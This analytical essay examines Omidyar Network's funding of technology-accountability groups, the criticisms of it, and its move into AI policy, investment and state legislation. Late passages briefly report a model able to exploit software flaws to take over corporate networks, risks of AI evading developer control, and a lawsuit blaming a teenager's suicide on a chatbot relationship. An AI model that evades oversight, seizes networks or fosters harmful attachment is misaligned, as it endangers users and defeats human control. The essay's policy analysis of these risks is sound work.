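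The database changed while the Free Beacon was reporting. On a Sunday in February 2023 it showed Accountable Tech's full $509,500. After the reporters asked about it on Monday, it listed only one grant to Accountable Tech, of $209,500, dated 24 October 2022, and the entries for Tech Oversight Project and Data for Progress were gone. Kanter said that staff had removed expired grants the previous Friday. The timing was unfortunate for an organisation that asks technology companies to be open, but her explanation may well be true, since Omidyar Network now keeps earlier grants on a separate list.

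Kanter also said that Omidyar Network had not ordered the boycott campaign, and that it supports organisations that share its vision but does "not direct their day-to-day activities". The dates partly support her, since the expired grant to Accountable Tech ran from 2021 to 2022 and Omidyar Network presumably agreed to it before Musk made his offer. The October 2022 grant is harder to explain this way, because Accountable Tech had written to the advertisers by then. Musk completed his purchase three days after that grant. Omidyar Network gave Accountable Tech a further $350,000 in the autumn of 2023, months after the Free Beacon's article.

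By then Omidyar Network knew what Accountable Tech did and chose to keep funding it. This need not have embarrassed anyone there, since Omidyar Network says openly that it supports organisations working for change and will "apply pressure to those that may be more resistant". Kanter denied giving instructions, which is believable, but she did not say whether her employer approved of the campaign, which it probably did.

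Whether Omidyar "bankrolls" Accountable Tech, in the words of the Free Beacon's headline, depends on who else funded the group. Accountable Tech is a trade name of North Fund, a larger nonprofit. North Fund's technology programme, which probably includes Accountable Tech, spent $1.26 million in 2022, according to North Fund's *Form 990*. If Accountable Tech had spent the entire $509,500 that year, the money would have covered about 40% of the programme's spending. The share of Accountable Tech's own budget could be higher, because the programme may include other projects. The sums were small for Omidyar Network. Its October 2022 grant equals 0.7% of the $30.4 million in grants it paid that year, according to its *Return of Private Foundation* (2025).

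### Is the funding itself concentrated power?

Greenwald thinks that a billionaire who pays for campaigns against powerful companies is exercising the same kind of power. His evidence comes from The Intercept, though he says Omidyar behaved well there and calls him "as good as it gets" among billionaire funders. Omidyar promised not to interfere in its journalism and, as far as Greenwald knows, never did, even when Greenwald attacked groups that Omidyar funded. Twice, when reporters planned stories about their split, Omidyar made clear that Greenwald could write what he liked.

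Greenwald argues that a funder can influence a newsroom even if he behaves well and gives no orders. The Intercept's senior editors earned far more than they could elsewhere, and Omidyar's money paid for nearly all of it. In Greenwald's account, the editors did not want to displease Omidyar, so they hired and published people whose opinions matched his Twitter feed. Greenwald resigned in 2020 over the site's handling of an article about Joe Biden, which he blames on the editors and not Omidyar.

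The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence for it is thin. Plenty of American journalists disliked Trump without a billionaire's encouragement, and the editors may simply have agreed with Omidyar. Greenwald also spent years as The Intercept's best-paid journalist while contradicting Omidyar, who paid him. The argument also depends on having a single funder, so it fits The Intercept much better than Accountable Tech or Whistleblower Aid, which had other sources of money.

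A more serious worry is that if Omidyar Network chooses groups that already share its vision, it can decide which critics of the platforms have the staff to be heard, even if it leaves those groups alone afterwards. Outsiders cannot easily make it choose differently. Omidyar Network's *Financial Statements* (2026) trace its contributions to the Pierre M. Omidyar Trust and put its net assets at $411 million at the end of 2025. Its investments earned $56.6 million that year, more than twice the $23.5 million it awarded in grants, so it could continue at this rate without new donors. Because it criticises the "unchecked power" of technology companies, it should expect questions about its own accountability.

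Still, Greenwald goes too far when he calls the power of such funders "limitless". InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site, puts Omidyar Network's grants at $73.5 million in 2020, and they have shrunk considerably since. Grantees also have to persuade lawmakers or advertisers who are free to refuse, whereas Facebook can change what billions of people see by altering its ranking. Haugen also had reason to want a wealthy ally. In a fundraising video, she said that Facebook had the resources, and perhaps the motivation, to ruin her life.

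The objection implies, at a minimum, that the public should know who is paying. Omidyar Network publishes its grants, which is how the Free Beacon found them. The Free Beacon reported that Accountable Tech had avoided questions about its donors for months. In May 2022 Musk wrote, "I wonder who funds them," which was a reasonable question.

### Do the campaigns threaten free speech?

Greenwald also objects that these campaigns aim to centralise control over what people may say online. He points out that Haugen was in London to testify about a bill that he says would punish companies for allowing "foul content".

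Haugen's Senate testimony doesn't fit this charge well. She criticised Facebook for choosing growth, virality and "reactiveness" over public safety, a complaint about how the company ranks and spreads posts. A platform could change its ranking without deleting anything. Luminate's stated aims, transparency and accountability, don't require deletions either. A law written in response could go further than Haugen did, and the 2017 paper from Omidyar's organisations had raised concerns about governments restricting debate.

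The objection has more force against the first letter to Twitter's advertisers. Accountable Tech and UltraViolet asked companies to withdraw their advertising if Musk lifted bans on politicians such as Trump, which is a demand about who may speak. The letter's defenders can answer that nobody is obliged to advertise on Twitter, that urging a boycott is itself free speech, and that the groups feared for the safety of "vulnerable and marginalized" people. Legally, this is a good answer, because the US constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, not advertisers.

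The tactic is less satisfying as a response to the worry about concentrated power. It works because the platform depends on advertisers for money. In 2017, Omidyar had blamed that dependence for much of the damage, and now groups he funded were using it to put pressure on Twitter. If the tactic succeeds, a few large advertisers gain influence over which politicians can use a major forum for public debate. Even people who think Trump's ban was right have reason to be uneasy about that, since the same advertisers could make the opposite demand.

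### Omidyar's interest in eBay

The Washington Examiner's *This billionaire could gain from the 'anti-monopoly' summit he's sponsoring* raises the last objection, arguing that Omidyar stands to profit from action against Amazon, one of eBay's main competitors. Omidyar Network co-sponsored the Anti-Monopoly Summit, where the main speaker was Lina Khan, who had sued Amazon as head of the FTC. Earlier in her career, Khan was legal director of the Open Markets Institute, which has called for antitrust action against Amazon. Two other sponsors had grants from Omidyar, $250,000 for the American Economic Liberties Project and $445,000 for Demand Progress. Omidyar Network's list has an entry from May 2023 that matches the first amount, and it shows $300,000 of the second.

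The Examiner relied on a 2020 filing that listed Omidyar as owning 23 million eBay shares. He left the board that September, after serving as chairman from 1998 to 2015, according to The Business of Business. His exact stake today is not public, but eBay's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists every shareholder known to own more than 5% of the company, or about 22 million shares on 15 April 2026, and Omidyar is not among them. He has therefore probably sold or given away some of the 23 million, though possibly only a small part. A shareholder's proposal in the same document values eBay at $40 billion, at which his stake would be worth between nothing and almost $2 billion.

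The Examiner also wrote that Democracy Fund has an endowment full of eBay stock. Any such endowment must have been small in 2024, when the organisation had total assets of $15.8 million and liabilities of $31.7 million, according to ProPublica's *Democracy Fund Inc*.

At the top of the range, the conflict of interest would be large. A 1% rise in eBay's share price would bring Omidyar about $20 million, nearly as much as Omidyar Network awarded in grants in 2025. But there is no evidence that financial gain is his motive, and it would explain only part of what he funds. Facebook's Marketplace does compete with eBay for second-hand sales, but it is hard to see how eBay gains when an advertiser leaves Twitter. Tougher rules for dominant platforms might also one day apply to eBay. A spokeswoman for Omidyar Network did not mention his shares in her answer to the Examiner, but said the organization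 had long supported strong antitrust enforcement for the sake of consumers and "all businesses".

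## How the criticism was extended to AI

Omidyar Network funded work on AI before its founder published his op-ed about social media. In January 2017 it joined the Knight Foundation and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in a $27 million fund for research on the ethics of AI. Their statement, quoted in Fortune (2017), began with the effect of algorithms on "the news stories we see". That autumn, Deb and colleagues criticised ranking systems that were AI of this sort. The organisation began working on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in 2023.

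Omidyar does not appear to have said anything public about AI under his own name. The closest is an entry in TIME's 2025 list of philanthropists, where Pillay (2025) credits him and his wife with helping to establish a public-private partnership on AI in the public interest. The idea that he has extended his criticism to AI is therefore an inference from what his organisation, Omidyar Network, publishes. It is a safe inference about the organisation but a weaker one about him.

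### From platform accountability to generative AI

Omidyar Network's *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (2023) lists platform accountability among the older work on which its AI programme builds, and links to the 2020 paper on platform power. It argues against leaving power over technology "in the hands of a few", a phrase that covers governments and rich people as well as companies. An article giving Omidyar Network's view in Stanford Social Innovation Review the same year explained that the organisation was working on AI because policymakers regretted having no rules for social media when it was new, and could still write some for AI.

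Some of the staff have stayed as well. Anamitra Deb, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and introduced the 2020 one, now runs programmes and policy. In 2025, Deb accused "Big Tech and Big AI" of tilting the playing field.

In July 2024 Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it would work only on technology's role in society, ending a strategy that had also covered the economy and "belonging". Its new mission was to bend the digital revolution toward "shared power, prosperity, and possibility". It set aside a quarter of its 2025 programme budget for parting grants to groups it would no longer fund under the new strategy. Omidyar Network's *From access to worker rights* (2025) lists the organisation's priorities for the new Trump administration, starting with curbing the power of Big Tech.

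Michele Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive, succeeded Mike Kubzansky as chief executive in April 2026. In March she told the Associated Press that she wanted a more diverse set of people to shape "the rules for the AI era". She planned to consult underrepresented communities, influence state legislatures, identify models for responsible data centres and support research that applies AI to things like healthcare. (The news agency disclosed that Omidyar Network helps pay for its coverage of AI.)

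She compared AI with social media most clearly that spring, in the Motherly interview *Raising kids in the age of AI*. She said that the industry had turned technology toward "profit and addiction", and that people could design AI better because they remembered the result. This is close to Omidyar's 2017 argument, although he was mainly worried about elections and she is mainly worried about children. In June she promoted the same ideas on the TechStuff podcast episode *You Didn't Get a Vote on AI's Future*.

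### Grants and state laws

Omidyar Network announced a $30 million commitment to generative AI in December 2023. The first recipients, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), included the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which was to bring workers' experiences of AI to legislators, and Humane Intelligence, which audits AI systems. The Collective Intelligence Project got money for public assemblies on AI. The Economic Security Project and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator were to develop proposals for publicly provided AI.

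A much larger sum followed in October 2025. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) describes a five-year coalition of ten foundations, co-chaired by Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation. The $500 million combines a shared fund with grants that each foundation makes independently. The shared fund has so far been modest. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million for a first group of organisations and $10 million for a later open call. One recipient of $500,000, the AI Now Institute, has written that investment in AI is about "hoarding power for the few". That is harsher than anything in Omidyar Network's own papers and should count as the grantee's opinion.

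The most direct attempt to change the law has been in California. Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* reports that Omidyar Network had put more than $10 million into organisations there over about 18 months, including several that lobby the legislature. Omidyar Network also endorsed 17 AI bills in 2025, though it later withdrew one endorsement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed nine. Deb called the number of bills signed "a very immediate metric of success", but it is a poor measure of influence because nobody knows which bills would have passed without the network's support.

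Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that Omidyar Network funds several nonprofits to create "an echo chamber". He has a point about appearances, since a legislator who hears from five groups may not realise that they share a funder. Deb replied that the money is tiny compared with what the industry can spend.

State laws matter more because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. When a House committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Omidyar Network (2025) urged Congress in May to reject it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, sparing more than 1,000 state bills, according to Tene (2025). Kubzansky thanked partners including Demand Progress and Tech Oversight Project, both grantees, for helping to remove it. Later that month, Omidyar Network (2025) called the White House's AI plan "a gift to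 already-powerful tech companies". In December, it condemned President Trump's executive order against state AI laws (Omidyar Network, 2025).

Kubzansky conceded the industry's best argument, that inconsistent state rules are a burden, and said Omidyar Network knew this well as an investor in AI companies. He wanted a federal law modelled on the best state laws.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, offered a version of that bargain. ArcaMax reported that their 269-page draft would create a federal framework and block state laws on AI development for three years. Omidyar Network does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft, but its grantee Tech Oversight Project has. The group's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports polls showing wide opposition in the sponsors' districts, though polls that a campaign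 group releases about its own cause are weak evidence of what voters think.

### Does the comparison with platforms hold?

The 2017 argument was about advertising, and it applies poorly to a service that people pay for. Facebook earns more the longer someone scrolls, while a company that charges for each use of its model earns more when customers have more work for it to do. Under a flat subscription, a heavy user costs the company money. But the difference is shrinking, as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on the free and cheapest paid plans. Once advertisers pay for a conversation, the company has the same reason as Facebook to prolong it and to learn about the user.

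Some of the harm doesn't depend on advertising, since a companion app that charges a monthly fee also gains if its users are too attached to leave. In an interview with The 19th (2025), Jawando gave the example of a lawsuit by a mother who blames her 14-year-old son's suicide on his relationship with a chatbot.

Network effects are much weaker in AI than in social media, because a chatbot is about as useful to someone whose friends all use a different one. The barrier for a new competitor is the cost of computing power. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* cites a JPMorgan estimate that companies will spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure in the next five years. That is a forbidding sum, but a newcomer can raise money from investors, who could not bring everyone's friends to a new social network. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded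 in 2021, was valued at $380 billion in its latest funding round, according to Gruber (2026). No rival to Facebook achieved anything similar in the decade that Scott Morton and Dinielli examined.

Much of the money came from companies that were already dominant, so Omidyar Network's comparison is better supported here. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $4 billion in 2024 and described Microsoft as a major investor in OpenAI. Google, which competes with both, owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings that Gruber quotes. It had no votes or board seat and could own no more than 15%, so ownership alone gave it little control. Still, the challengers' dependence on incumbents for capital makes the AI industry less independent than a list of company names suggests.

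Omidyar Network also invests in AI. In 2024 it spent $1.5 million on Anthropic shares, alongside two other foundations, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its holding. Omidyar Network (2024) praised the company's governance and hoped that investors who shared its mission would help to protect it. Kubzansky said that he was "under no illusions" about how much influence such a small stake would buy. By spring 2026 the foundations' combined stake had risen about 30-fold, according to ImpactAlpha. If Omidyar Network kept its shares, they would have been worth roughly $45 million, almost twice what it awarded in grants in 2025. An organisation that comments on AI law should disclose such an interest each time, and Kubzansky's statements did at least say that Omidyar Network invests in the industry.

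Prices are the best evidence against the comparison. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, and companies with secure monopolies rarely cut prices like this. Developers, many of them Chinese, also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Unlike Facebook's users, AI customers pay money and can see what they get for it.

Low prices during a spending race are only modest reassurance about how AI companies will treat users later. Scott Morton and Dinielli argue that Facebook, too, treated its users better while they were still choosing a network. Investors who have paid for trillions of dollars of data centres will want their money back, and some of today's competitors will probably not survive. The charge that AI is a monopoly like Facebook is therefore, for now, mostly a prediction. But power is already concentrated in a broader sense, because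 a few companies decide what the most capable systems may do and who may use them.

### Should powerful AI be widely shared?

In one such decision, in spring 2026, Anthropic limited the distribution of its new model, Mythos. It had found that the model could identify thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them within hours to take over corporate networks.

People who worry about misuse can point to this case as a reason for letting only a few companies control such systems. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse requests, ban a user, or give software makers time to repair the flaws before anyone else has access. After a developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this. Others can train away the model's refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Attackers also have an advantage, because they need only one unrepaired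 system while defenders have to protect all of them. A biological weapon would be worse, because a software update can't fix the vulnerability it exploits. Governments can also supervise a few companies more easily than thousands of anonymous users.

The objection is that nobody elected Anthropic to make this decision. ImpactAlpha noted that no rule or regulator required it to hold Mythos back. A competitor with the same model could have sold it to everyone. A company that limits distribution also chooses who can repair their systems first. Jawando told the Associated Press that safe use of AI "shouldn't be just one company's mantra" and complained that the country lacked a public framework. That week the Trump administration was retaliating against Anthropic for refusing the government unrestricted military use of its technology. The episode supports her argument because it shows how fragile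 a company's voluntary limits are, but it also shows the risk of leaving the decision to whichever government is in office.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because access to a model is separate from authority over the rules. A law could restrict the most dangerous systems while a public body, answerable to courts and legislators, sets the criteria. Most of what Omidyar Network asks for, such as audits, legal liability and outside evaluation, would fit that arrangement.

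Open-weight models create a real conflict between openness and safety. In a 2023 paper, Omidyar Network named bioweapons among the harms to avoid and promised to support open-source infrastructure. In a July 2025 statement, it welcomed the White House's endorsement of open-source models. Neither document specifies how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private. David Siegel, whose family foundation belongs to Humanity AI, argued in Fortune in July 2026 that closing off AI would repeat a mistake the software industry nearly made in the 1980s. The analogy works for ordinary models, where openness lowers prices and lets outsiders check companies' claims. It is much less convincing for a model that can break into corporate networks within hours, because the case for restricting such a model is stronger.

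### Extinction and loss of control

Omidyar Network has said little about whether AI could escape human control or kill everyone. Axios reported that its $30 million commitment in 2023 was meant to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. Omidyar Network had commissioned focus groups, whose participants wanted harms such as racial bias and deepfakes addressed first. Focus groups are a reasonable way to learn what people care about, but they can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

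It did not dismiss the subject, however. The 2023 paper referred to "current and extreme harms", and the Stanford Social Innovation Review article quoted the well-known statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The paper also warned that society had "only two to three years" before models became too sophisticated to audit or inspect, which is close to a worry about losing control. That period ended in September 2026.

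Omidyar Network does not appear to have published a newer position, though the debate has since changed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Omidyar Network had bought shares in Anthropic partly because of the company's reputation for safety.

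It has gone further in the legislation it supports than in its statements. Newsom signed nine bills it had endorsed, including California's AI safety law, SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control.
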